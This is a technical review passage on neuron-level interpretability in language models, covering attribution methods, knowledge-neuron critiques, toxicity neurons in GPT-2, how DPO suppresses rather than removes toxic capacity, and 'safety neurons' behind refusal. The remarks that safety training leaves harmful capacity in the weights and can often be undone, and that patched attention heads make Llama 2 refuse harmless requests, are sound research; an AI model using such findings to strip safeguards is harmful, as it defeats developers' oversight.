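RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. Each cell gives the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

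| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |

RelP's improvement for MLP outputs is large, but these are the outputs of whole layers, not single neurons. Replacing a layer's output is a much bigger change than replacing one neuron's activation, so a straight line fits it less well. One badly estimated layer can also greatly lower the correlation, and attribution patching is known to do badly on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The near-zero correlation in GPT-2 large therefore doesn't mean that attribution patching is useless for neurons, and the Pythia results suggest that it works fairly well for them. RelP's advantage also shrinks in the largest model tested, Qwen2 with 7 billion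 parameters, where the correlation for MLP outputs rises only from 0.47 to 0.62.

RelP doesn't solve the GELU example. Φ(−3) is 0.0013, so the estimate is 0.007, which has the right sign but is far below 1.96. The rule for layer normalization also causes a problem, because it holds s constant. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small work mainly by changing s, so RelP misses this effect and would presumably rank them near the bottom. This matters for a later comparison of neurons with other units, which uses RelP to choose the neurons.

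### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim to come out of gradient scores is that facts are stored in a few MLP neurons each. Dai, Dong and colleagues made it in 2021 in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave a model prompts with a missing word, such as the capital of Canada, and scored each neuron by integrated gradients between zero and its actual activation m:

score = m · (average of ∂P/∂m between 0 and m)

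Here P is the probability of the correct answer. Because integrated gradients is exact along a single neuron's path, this score equals P(m) − P(0), which is how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation and has the same problems, including that it misses a neuron's contribution when backups compensate for its removal.

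Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested the claim with the same method. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum, then selected those kept on at least 70% of the prompts. If this left fewer than two neurons or more than five, they adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five remained. The small number of neurons is therefore partly a result of the search procedure. Even for a fact that depended on 200 neurons, the search would return two to five if some threshold left that many.

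Dai and colleagues had shown that setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and left the probabilities of other tokens largely unchanged. Niu and colleagues asked whether any of this was specific to facts. They ran the search on grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". Their main results are for BERT.

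The search worked just as well, finding one neuron for singular determiners and one for plural ones. It found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") and merely more common with plural ones. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, and this only approximates the grammatical rule.

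Editing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of the sentence pairs before the edit and 94.8% after it, the largest drop among the four kinds of agreement compared. For factual knowledge, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on two other models and two datasets, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

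A defender of knowledge neurons could accept that the method finds neurons for grammar, and say that MLP layers store grammar as well as facts. The weak effect of editing is harder to explain. Other neurons may hold copies of the fact, or later layers may make up for the loss, as they do in the experiments on whole layers and heads. But either explanation would contradict the original claim that the fact is located in two to five neurons. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge.

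They also tested ROME, an editing method that changes an MLP layer's weights instead of a few activations. In GPT-2 XL it produced the intended answer for at least 96% of edits, but the edits were shallow. After an edit that made the model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model's completions directed people with a toothache to a lawyer but still directed people with "tooth pain" to a dentist.

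Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, partly defend the idea of knowledge neurons but drop the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of them. They searched for the neurons behind several wordings of each fact in a GPT-2 model and two Llama models. They scored each fact's consistency by dividing the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for any wording. Depending on the search method and the threshold, they classed 44% to 60% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2 and 76% to 85% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Even the "consistent" facts in GPT-2 had average scores of only 0.21 to 0.29, so most of their neurons appeared for just one wording.

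Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons found for one wording in GPT-2 and checked whether the model also lost the fact in other wordings. The success rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 for consistent facts but only 0.09 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the rate for inconsistent facts to 0.60 but roughly tripled perplexity on ordinary text. They conclude that the neurons correspond to the wording of a question rather than to the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. This explanation fits the data better than the original claim. It also means the neurons are much less useful for editing or deleting a fact, because nobody can list every way of asking about it.

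### Whether the neurons recur, and whether they are specific to the task

The same problem appears outside factual recall. Li and Subramani tested for it on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked components with EAP-IG and RelP and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from individual MLP neurons and another from attention heads and whole MLP layers.

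They measured *reuse* and the *specificity gap*. Reuse is the average share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy on a task falls when they set that task's circuit to zero than when they set another task's circuit to zero.

| Unit | Reuse (median): EAP-IG | Reuse (median): RelP | Specificity gap: EAP-IG | Specificity gap: RelP |
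|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent, but largely because the same MLP layers appear in the circuit for every task. Removing the addition circuit harms other tasks about as much as removing those tasks' own circuits. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but they contain only a small fraction of the neurons that the methods select on any one example. Few neurons remained in any circuit when Li and Subramani required each neuron to appear in 85% of examples.

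A reuse of 4% is still far more than chance would produce. If the methods picked 10% of neurons at random each time, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. In the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which has 229,376 MLP neurons, a reuse of 3.9% corresponds to a circuit of roughly 900 to 1,800 neurons. Setting these neurons to zero usually harmed task performance seriously, so a core of important neurons seems to exist. The exception was indirect object identification, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged.

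The results also depend heavily on the choice of method. For the same task, the neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 16% of their combined members. For circuits of heads and layers, the overlap was 23% between the two methods, but 56% between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore altered those circuits more than changing the task did. A claim that particular neurons perform a task should at least be confirmed with a second method.

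In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found similar specificity in much larger models. They applied attribution patching to MLP neurons on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The tasks fell into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

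Han and colleagues checked the gradient scores by ablation, setting the selected neurons to the values they had on an altered version of each problem. This lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. The separation was sharpest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4% and less than 0.5%, respectively. They ranked neurons for a task as a whole, so their result is compatible with low reuse of neurons from one example to the next.

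In GPT-2, the same analysis separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. GPT-2 did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. A gradient score measures what changes the model's output, whether or not the output is right, so even perfectly accurate scores from GPT-2 wouldn't reveal how a model does a task that GPT-2 can't do.

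## Experiments on toxicity in GPT-2

GPT-2 fails at most reasoning tasks, but it can easily produce insults and obscenities, which makes toxicity a good test case for most of the methods described so far. Researchers can also train GPT-2 to be less toxic and check which neurons change.

### Neurons that promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to detect toxicity from the activations of GPT-2 medium. They used 561,808 online comments, each labeled toxic or non-toxic, from a dataset released by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The probe's input was the last-layer residual stream, averaged over all the tokens in a comment. They trained it on 90% of the comments, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. How good this is depends on the share of toxic comments, since a classifier that called every comment non-toxic would score 90% if only 10% were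 toxic.

The probe's weights form a vector W of 1,024 numbers, the same length as a value vector in this model, so Lee and colleagues could rank the value vectors by cosine similarity to W. They kept the top 128. A neuron with one of these value vectors pushes the residual stream towards W whenever its activation is positive. The ranking uses only output weights, so it finds neurons that promote toxic text but doesn't show what makes them fire.

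Vocabulary projection, which ranks tokens by their dot product with a value vector, suggests that these neurons promote different kinds of toxic text. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". Neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and neuron 255 in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Another neuron in layer 19 promotes sexual terms. Lee and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to find the main directions along which the 128 vectors lie. The top direction promotes insults and swear words, and the next two promote sexual words. GPT-2 medium therefore probably has several features that people group together as toxicity, rather than one.

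### Subtracting a value vector

To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, Lee and colleagues subtracted one of them from the last-layer residual stream during generation:

x ← x − αv

The prompts were 1,199 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because language models tend to continue them in extremely toxic ways. Perspective, an automatic rating service from Jigsaw, gave each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues set α so that the resulting perplexity was close to that of a model they had trained with DPO. They also measured the token overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations. This overlap is also an F1 score, but it measures text quality, not classifier accuracy.

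| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Value vector of layer 19, neuron 770 subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Top direction of the 128 vectors subtracted | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| Probe subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

Subtracting αv, a multiple of neuron 770's value vector, from the residual stream at the end of the model cut toxicity by a third. This is *steering*, which pushes the residual stream in a chosen direction whether or not the neuron fired. Ablating the neuron would remove only what it had added in layer 19, and the later layers could then react. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a third of the model's toxicity depends on neuron 770.

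If neuron 770's activation is zero on some prompt, ablating it changes nothing, but subtracting its value vector still makes swear words less likely. Apart from the final normalization, the subtraction changes each token's score by −α(u · v), so subtracting any vector that has large dot products with swear words should have a similar effect. Subtracting the probe, which isn't a neuron, worked better than subtracting the value vector. The experiment is good evidence that these directions promote toxic words, but we learn little from it about how much the model relies on neuron 770.

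### What DPO changes

DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let P₀ be the probability that the original model gives to a text, and P the probability that the model gives to it during training. For a preferred text y₊ and a rejected text y₋,

g = log(P(y₊)/P₀(y₊)) − log(P(y₋)/P₀(y₋))

loss = log(1 + e^(−βg))

Here g measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred text and away from the rejected text. The constant β determines how soon further increases in g stop reducing the loss by much. At the start, g is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.13 when g reaches 20.

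Lee and colleagues made 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia prompts. GPT-2 medium wrote the preferred continuations in the ordinary way and the rejected ones with PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations as it writes to make a classifier more confident that the text has some property. Using their own toxicity probe as the classifier is a slight weakness, because DPO may have changed the model along the probe's direction more than it would have if people had picked the rejected texts. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

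DPO barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But when the model continued the 1,199 prompts, the toxic neurons' average activations were lower than before. Lee and colleagues also looked at 295 prompts that had originally led to a particular swear word. The layers that raised the word's probability most were all MLP layers, and after DPO the word's probability rose far less.

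If a neuron's key vector hasn't changed, its activation can fall only if its input changes. Lee and colleagues found that the residual stream reaching layer 19 had shifted in a fairly consistent direction, away from the inputs that activate neuron 770. They traced the shift to many small changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They could still contribute to it because most GPT-2 neurons have slightly negative activations, which reverse the direction of what they add.

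Small changes to many neurons can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 in the direction opposite to the shift. Each neuron then adds 0.0001 in the direction of the shift, and together they add 1. This could be enough to deactivate a later neuron, although no single value vector has changed noticeably. Lee and colleagues suspect the changes are so small because the loss compares the model with its original version, which discourages large departures.

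They conclude that DPO teaches the model to bypass its toxic neurons rather than remove them. The capacity to write toxic text remains in the weights, which may help explain why people can often undo safety training. However, lower activations in the toxic neurons don't prove that those neurons account for the lower toxicity. The same shift in the residual stream reaches thousands of other neurons and also affects the final scores directly.

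### How much of the reduction the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to measure how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons. Lee co-wrote this paper, which partly revises his earlier account. The team trained GPT-2 medium with DPO again and copied the activations of chosen neurons from the trained model into the original one. If the toxic neurons explain DPO's effect, copying their activations should make the original model about as harmless as the trained one.

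They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a BERT-based classifier. The original model scored 0.545 and the DPO model 0.210, a drop of 0.335. They defined toxic neurons in two ways. One set contained the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe. A smaller set contained 59 neurons whose value vectors had at least one toxic token, as judged by GPT-4o, among the ten they promote most. Patching the 59 neurons lowered the score to 0.479, which is 19.7% of DPO's drop. Patching the 256 neurons lowered it to 0.465, or 23.9% of the drop.

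So these neurons alone do not account for most of the reduction. Still, they account for a fifth of it, which is a lot for 59 of the model's 98,304 neurons (0.06%). The share was usually smaller in three larger models, where the 256 most similar neurons accounted for 3.1% of the drop in Llama, 2.5% in Gemma and 16.5% in Mistral.

To find where the rest came from, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to the toxic direction had fallen:

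Δ = (m_before v_before − m_after v_after) · W / ‖W‖

In GPT-2 medium, Δ was positive for 57,501 neurons (58%), meaning they pushed less towards toxicity after DPO. The researchers divided these neurons into four groups by the signs of the value vector's dot product with the probe and the neuron's average activation before DPO. A value vector is *toxic-aligned* if its dot product with the probe is positive and *anti-toxic-aligned* if it is negative.

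| Value vector | Activation before DPO | What DPO does to the activation | Share of the 57,501 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned | Positive | Lowers it | 6.9% |
| Toxic-aligned | Negative | Makes it more negative | 39.1% |
| Anti-toxic-aligned | Positive | Raises it | 3.2% |
| Anti-toxic-aligned | Negative | Brings it closer to zero | 50.9% |

The largest group consists of neurons with anti-toxic value vectors and negative activations. These neurons push the residual stream slightly towards toxicity, because the two minus signs cancel. DPO brings their activations closer to zero, which weakens this effect. The two groups with negative activations are so large because about 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have negative activations on average. In the three larger models, only around half do, and the four groups are similar in size.

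Yang and colleagues then patched the groups, adding one at a time:

| Neurons given their post-DPO activations | Toxicity | Share of DPO's drop | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0% | 0.193 |
| Toxic-aligned, positive | 0.407 | 41.2% | 0.191 |
| + anti-toxic-aligned, negative | 0.216 | 98.2% | 0.183 |
| + toxic-aligned, negative | 0.194 | 104.8% | 0.170 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 121.2% | 0.170 |
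| DPO model, for comparison | 0.210 | 100% | 0.195 |

Two groups are enough to match DPO's reduction in toxicity almost exactly. All four together reduce toxicity more than DPO does, but the text gets worse, since F1 falls to 0.170, whereas DPO slightly raises F1.

A result above 100% is possible because the researchers patched only neurons whose contributions to toxicity DPO had reduced, leaving out the 42% whose contributions had not fallen. The patch therefore keeps DPO's helpful changes without the harmful ones. When they patched the neurons whose contributions had risen, toxicity increased, as expected.

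The groups also just sort neurons by sign. Any direction in the residual stream, such as one for cooking, would divide the neurons into four groups in the same way. There is no evidence that a typical neuron in these groups detects toxicity or has a value vector that a person would recognize as toxic. The patching does show that many contributions, each too weak to notice on its own, have a large combined effect.

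The percentages are less certain because Yang and colleagues averaged each neuron's post-DPO activation over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. If they held the neurons at these averages, the neurons could no longer respond to the text, and some of the drop in toxicity might come from that and not from DPO's changes. Patching in averages from the *original* model would show how much. But freezing over half of a model's neurons should also badly damage its predictions, and log perplexity stayed at 3.08, so they may instead have shifted each activation by the average difference, a much gentler change. The experiment also tests only whether the new activations are sufficient to reduce toxicity, and the percentages could be different in a test of whether they are necessary.

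In a further experiment, the researchers selected the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe and, without using the DPO model's activations, changed each one's activation by 1% in whichever direction reduced its contribution to toxicity. The toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.203, slightly below DPO's, and F1 fell to 0.183. This makes it more plausible that DPO works through small changes to a great many neurons, but doesn't prove it, since subtracting the probe from the last layer also reduced toxicity, to 0.310, without involving any particular neurons.

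*Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, a draft of the same work, attributed only 4.9% of the reduction to toxic neurons. That figure comes from projections onto the probe, as in the formula for Δ, while the 19.7% and 23.9% are shares of the change in toxicity scores.

With projections, the choice of denominator matters a lot because some neurons' contributions fall while others' rise. For example, if the decreases add up to 50 and the increases to 40, the net decrease is 10. Toxic neurons that account for 5 of the 50 would then make up 10% of the total decrease but 50% of the net decrease. The draft may also have defined toxic neurons differently. Patching is the better guide to the model's behaviour because a projection leaves out how later layers respond.

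### Damping the neurons that detect toxicity

Lee's and Yang's teams chose neurons by their output weights. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) chose them by their activations and then tested whether the choice affected what the model wrote. Their method, AurA, treats each neuron as a toxicity classifier. They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from the Jigsaw data and, for each sentence, recorded each neuron's highest value before the nonlinearity. They then calculated each neuron's AUROC, the share of pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic sentence in which the toxic sentence gets the higher value.

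AurA multiplies the neuron's value before the nonlinearity by

damping factor = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) if AUROC > 0.5, and 1 otherwise

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a factor of 0, so AurA sets its output to 0. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half of its value, one with 0.6 keeps 80%, and one at or below 0.5 is unchanged. Users don't have to choose how many neurons to change or by how much. The factors can be built into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed.

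Because AurA applies its factor before the nonlinearity, it weakens GPT-2 neurons that fire strongly but can make inactive neurons subtract more of their value vectors. For example, halving an input of −3 to −1.5 changes the activation from −0.004 to −0.10, which is 25 times as large. If a neuron's value vector promotes toxic words, both effects should reduce toxicity.

Some of the units are also not MLP neurons as defined here, because Suau and colleagues included all linear layers outside the attention blocks. In GPT-2, their units therefore include the coordinates of each MLP layer's output as well as its neurons.

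On 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, AurA lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity by 24%, from 0.382 to 0.289. Setting selected neurons to zero lowered it only to 0.348. With AurA, perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 29.07 to 28.11, and accuracy on common-sense questions stayed at 0.389. But Wikipedia contains few insults, so we couldn't tell from this perplexity whether the model had become worse at predicting angry forum posts or crime novels. AurA worked better in larger models, and in Mistral it cut toxicity by more than half, from 0.380 to 0.173.

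These results seem to contradict the earlier evidence that models often don't need their most selective neurons. A control in another model, MPT-7B, strengthens this apparent contradiction. Damping random neurons in MPT-7B worsened perplexity and barely changed toxicity, while halving the values of a well-chosen number of top detectors cut toxicity by a factor of up to 2.3. But AurA changes many neurons at once, so it can work even if no single detector matters much. It also damps neurons with an AUROC of 0.51 by 2%. Given how much Yang and colleagues achieved with 1% changes to half of GPT-2 medium, these weak detectors could account for a good part of AurA's effect in GPT-2 XL.

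In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) make two criticisms of AurA, one of which is that most of its "experts" barely distinguish toxic text from harmless text. In four other models, 11% to 23% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, but only 4% to 9% had one above 0.55. They interpret this as near-random behaviour, but if the neurons were random, about half of them should be above 0.5, and far fewer were. Something must have made most neurons score lower on toxic comments than on harmless ones. It may have been text length, because a neuron's maximum activation tends to be lower in a shorter text, and toxic comments may have been shorter on average. The same bias could affect AurA's ranking.

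Their other criticism is that AurA doesn't distinguish neurons that detect toxicity from neurons that generate it. If AurA damps mainly detectors, the model may become less toxic because it no longer detects that a prompt is abusive and so doesn't continue in the same tone. If so, AurA should help most after toxic prompts. In GPT-2 XL it lowered the score more after harmless prompts (from 0.282 to 0.183) than after toxic ones (from 0.751 to 0.679). This is weak evidence against the explanation, and in Mistral the absolute drop was larger after toxic prompts.

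Shaik and colleagues propose an alternative that finds directions in the final vocabulary matrix that are more active when the model is about to write a toxic word, and shrinks them without changing the neurons. In GPT-2 XL this lowered toxicity from 8.80% to 8.01%, and in their rerun AurA lowered it to 8.1%. This difference is too small to suggest that targeting generation works better in this model. The rerun does cast doubt on the size of AurA's effect in GPT-2 XL, since its relative reduction of 8% is only a third of what Suau and colleagues reported.

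### Whether toxicity is in early or late layers

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared activations on toxic and neutral prompts in five language models and found that toxicity was concentrated in early MLP layers, though the pattern varied between architectures. This looks incompatible with Lee and colleagues' conclusion, since the seven toxic neurons they list as examples are all in layers 12 to 19 of GPT-2 medium's 24. When Beniwal and Singh suppressed the layers and neurons they had found, either by scaling activations while the model ran or by making a small edit to the weights, toxicity fell consistently across 90 configurations.

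Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, also point to early layers, this time in GPT-2 XL. They used 1,298 prompts that seem innocuous but lead to toxic continuations. They obscured the most toxic phrase in each prompt, restored the original activations in one part of the model at a time, and measured how far the probability of the toxic continuation recovered. For most prompts, restoring the first six layers had the largest effect.

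| Study | Evidence | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Value vectors similar to a last-layer probe | Layers 12 to 19 of 24 (listed examples) |
| Yang and colleagues | Fall in contributions to a last-layer probe after DPO | Increasingly towards the last layers |
| Shaik and colleagues | How well each layer's activations classify toxic text | About 60% to 80% of the way through, in models that predict the next word |
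| Das and colleagues | Recovery after obscuring part of the prompt | First 6 of 48 layers |
| Beniwal and Singh | Difference in activations between toxic and neutral prompts | Early MLP layers |

The difference between processing toxic text and producing it explains most of the disagreement. The first MLP layer receives each token's vector almost unchanged, so it can respond immediately to a swear word in the prompt. Comparing toxic and neutral prompts therefore tends to reveal differences in early layers. Lee and colleagues looked for neurons that promote toxic *output* by comparing value vectors with a probe trained on the last layer. This method favours later layers, whose outputs are already in a form that the last layer can use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their own results.

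Das and colleagues' experimental design also favours early layers, as Vig and colleagues' did for gender bias, because all the later layers can use what is restored in an early layer at the obscured phrase. Das and colleagues' example for MLP layers restores ten layers at a time, which is too coarse to single out six.

Early detection and late promotion could easily be two stages of one process, in which early neurons detect abusive words in the prompt and this leads later neurons to make more such words likely. Suppressing either stage would then reduce toxicity. Lee's account of DPO fits this well, since changes in earlier layers lower the activations of the toxic neurons in later ones. None of these studies tested the link directly, for example by suppressing the early detectors and checking whether neuron 770 fires less.

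The findings of Shaik and colleagues and of Beniwal and Singh are harder to reconcile. Both teams studied how models respond to toxic text, but one points to the later middle of the network and the other to the beginning. They used different models and measures. A layer can show a large average difference between toxic and neutral text and still classify individual texts poorly if its activations vary a lot for other reasons. Architecture also makes a difference. For these reasons, we can't infer much about GPT-2 from either result.

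Finding the layers where toxicity is "stored" also doesn't guarantee that editing them will reduce it most. Das and colleagues edited the weights of several MLP layers so that GPT-2 XL would respond to the prompts with a stock refusal. Before the edits, 62.86% of its continuations were toxic. Editing the identified layers reduced this to 53.42%, while editing randomly chosen layers reduced it to 28.61%. Perplexity rose from 78 to about 106 in both cases, but the random edits produced less coherent text. When the researchers instead tried to delete the toxic continuations without specifying a replacement, editing the identified layers gave the better balance between toxicity and perplexity.

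### The scorers behind the numbers

All these conclusions depend on automated toxicity classifiers. Lee and colleagues and Das and colleagues used Perspective, while Yang and colleagues used Detoxify. Suau and colleagues used a RoBERTa-based classifier because Google could withdraw Perspective at any time. The scores aren't comparable between papers. Unmodified GPT-2 medium scores 0.453 with Perspective and 0.545 with Detoxify on the same 1,199 prompts, although differences in how the teams generated text may account for some of the gap. For unmodified GPT-2 XL, three papers report toxicity of 0.382, 8.80% and 62.86%, but they used different prompts and aggregated the scores differently.

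Suau and colleagues checked their classifier against Perspective and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They describe 0.66 as high agreement, but it still allows a lot of disagreement about which texts are toxic. If each scorer labeled 10% of texts toxic, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that each labeled harmless about 31% of the texts the other labeled toxic. An effect the size of AurA's in GPT-2 XL could plausibly be much larger or smaller with a different scorer.

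Using several scorers helps, and Beniwal and Singh report that relying on only one systematically underestimates toxicity. This may be partly true by definition, because if a text counts as toxic whenever either of two scorers flags it, adding the second scorer can never lower the measured toxicity.

More seriously, the scorers are not independent of the methods they evaluate. Jigsaw released the comments used to train the probes and rank AurA's neurons. It also developed Perspective, and Detoxify was trained on comments from the same series of datasets. The probes, AurA's ranking and both scorers may therefore miss the same kinds of toxicity. If they mainly detect swear words, a probe will find the direction for swear words, the neurons most similar to it will be swear-word neurons, and suppressing them will lower the toxicity score even if the model merely switches to politely worded contempt.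 GPT-2 medium has the vocabulary for this, as the neurons that promote "hypocritical" and "coward" show.

Toxicity scores can also fall because a model has stopped making sense. When Shaik and colleagues set GPT-2 XL's toxicity detectors to zero, toxicity fell from 8.80% to 1%, but perplexity rose from 22 to 802. The papers therefore report perplexity as well, but perplexity on Wikipedia measures how well a model predicts existing neutral prose, so it can miss damage to the text the model writes. In Yang and colleagues' patching experiment, perplexity didn't change while F1 fell by 12%. Human raters could catch both polite contempt and subtle loss of quality. Suau and colleagues included a human evaluation, which also found less toxicity with AurA.

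## Experiments on refusal in larger models

Refusal is harder than toxicity to study in GPT-2. Chat models decline to explain how to build a bomb because developers train them to, and GPT-2 was never trained this way. It may have neurons that respond to dangerous requests and others that promote the word "sorry", but nothing in its training encouraged a connection between them. A "refusal neuron" in GPT-2 could therefore at most detect harmful requests.

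*SafeEvo* (2026) reports that newer models with no training beyond next-word prediction refused 15% to 48% of harmful queries, probably because recent web text contains many chatbot conversations. GPT-2's training text predates those chatbots. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) found that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but that this distinction controls refusal only after fine-tuning. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model that later becomes worse at refusing can still represent which requests are harmful.

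No published study appears to have trained GPT-2 itself to refuse harmful requests and then looked for the neurons responsible. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) ran the closest small-model experiment in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They trained minGPT, a small GPT implementation, on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on. Only the combination determines whether an input is unsafe, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. They then trained the model to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token.

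Jain and colleagues found that all three training methods they tried, including DPO, made small changes to the MLP weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs. The changes moved these inputs towards directions that the weights map to zero. They found similar patterns in Llama models, but they analyzed whole weight matrices, so their results don't identify individual neurons.

### Safety neurons

The main neuron-level evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), later revised for NeurIPS 2025. The study trained three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) to hold conversations, then used DPO to make a second, safer version of each. The revised paper adds a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

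To find the neurons that safety training had changed, the researchers ran both versions on the same text and compared each neuron's activations:

change score = √(average of (a_before − a_after)² over the generated tokens)

They called the neurons with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, *safety neurons*. A high score doesn't mean that a neuron affects safety, so they also patched these neurons. Ordinary activation patching measures one prediction, whereas a refusal is many tokens long. They therefore repeated the patch for every token:

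1. Run the safer model on the prompt and the response so far, and store the safety neurons' activations.
2. Run the original model on the same text with those activations copied in.
3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the response, and start again.

A separate model scored how harmful each response was. The effect of the patch is the share of the safety difference between the two versions that it recovers. Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a summary of the revised paper, lists the results for four sets of harmful prompts:

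| Model | Average share recovered | Range across the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 88% | 73–101% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 80% | 74–90% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 87% | 79–96% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 79% | 68–83% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure as over 90%, which is higher than any of these averages. Still, the effect is large, and the patch barely changed the models' general abilities. Patching the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The effect also shrank quickly when the researchers patched sets of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking instead of the top 20,000.

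The training method made this kind of result more likely. The researchers used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights alone and learns multipliers for activations, and they applied it only to MLP neurons. Training Llama 2 therefore adjusted one number for each of its 352,256 neurons, or about 0.005% of its parameters. Any difference between the two versions has to start in the MLP neurons, so patching all of them should recover 100% by construction. The finding that 5% of them recover most of the difference is still informative. But the experiment can't show whether MLP neurons would matter as much if training could also change attention, and the researchers say they don't know what full fine-tuning would do.

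Attention does seem to matter in other models. *Refusal mechanisms* reports that patching a small set of attention heads was enough to make Llama 2's official chat version refuse harmless requests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, also identify "safety neurons", but they define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, and most of the ones they find are in attention layers. These neurons make up less than 1% of the parameters. Two papers that both report sparse safety neurons may therefore describe almost entirely different parts of a model.

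The patched activations also depend on computation outside the safety neurons. At every token, the safer model processes the whole text, and its earlier layers influence the activations that the researchers copy. The 5% of neurons may carry a refusal signal that depends on many others. The experiment shows that their activations are nearly enough to transfer the safer behaviour, but not that these neurons identify which requests are harmful.

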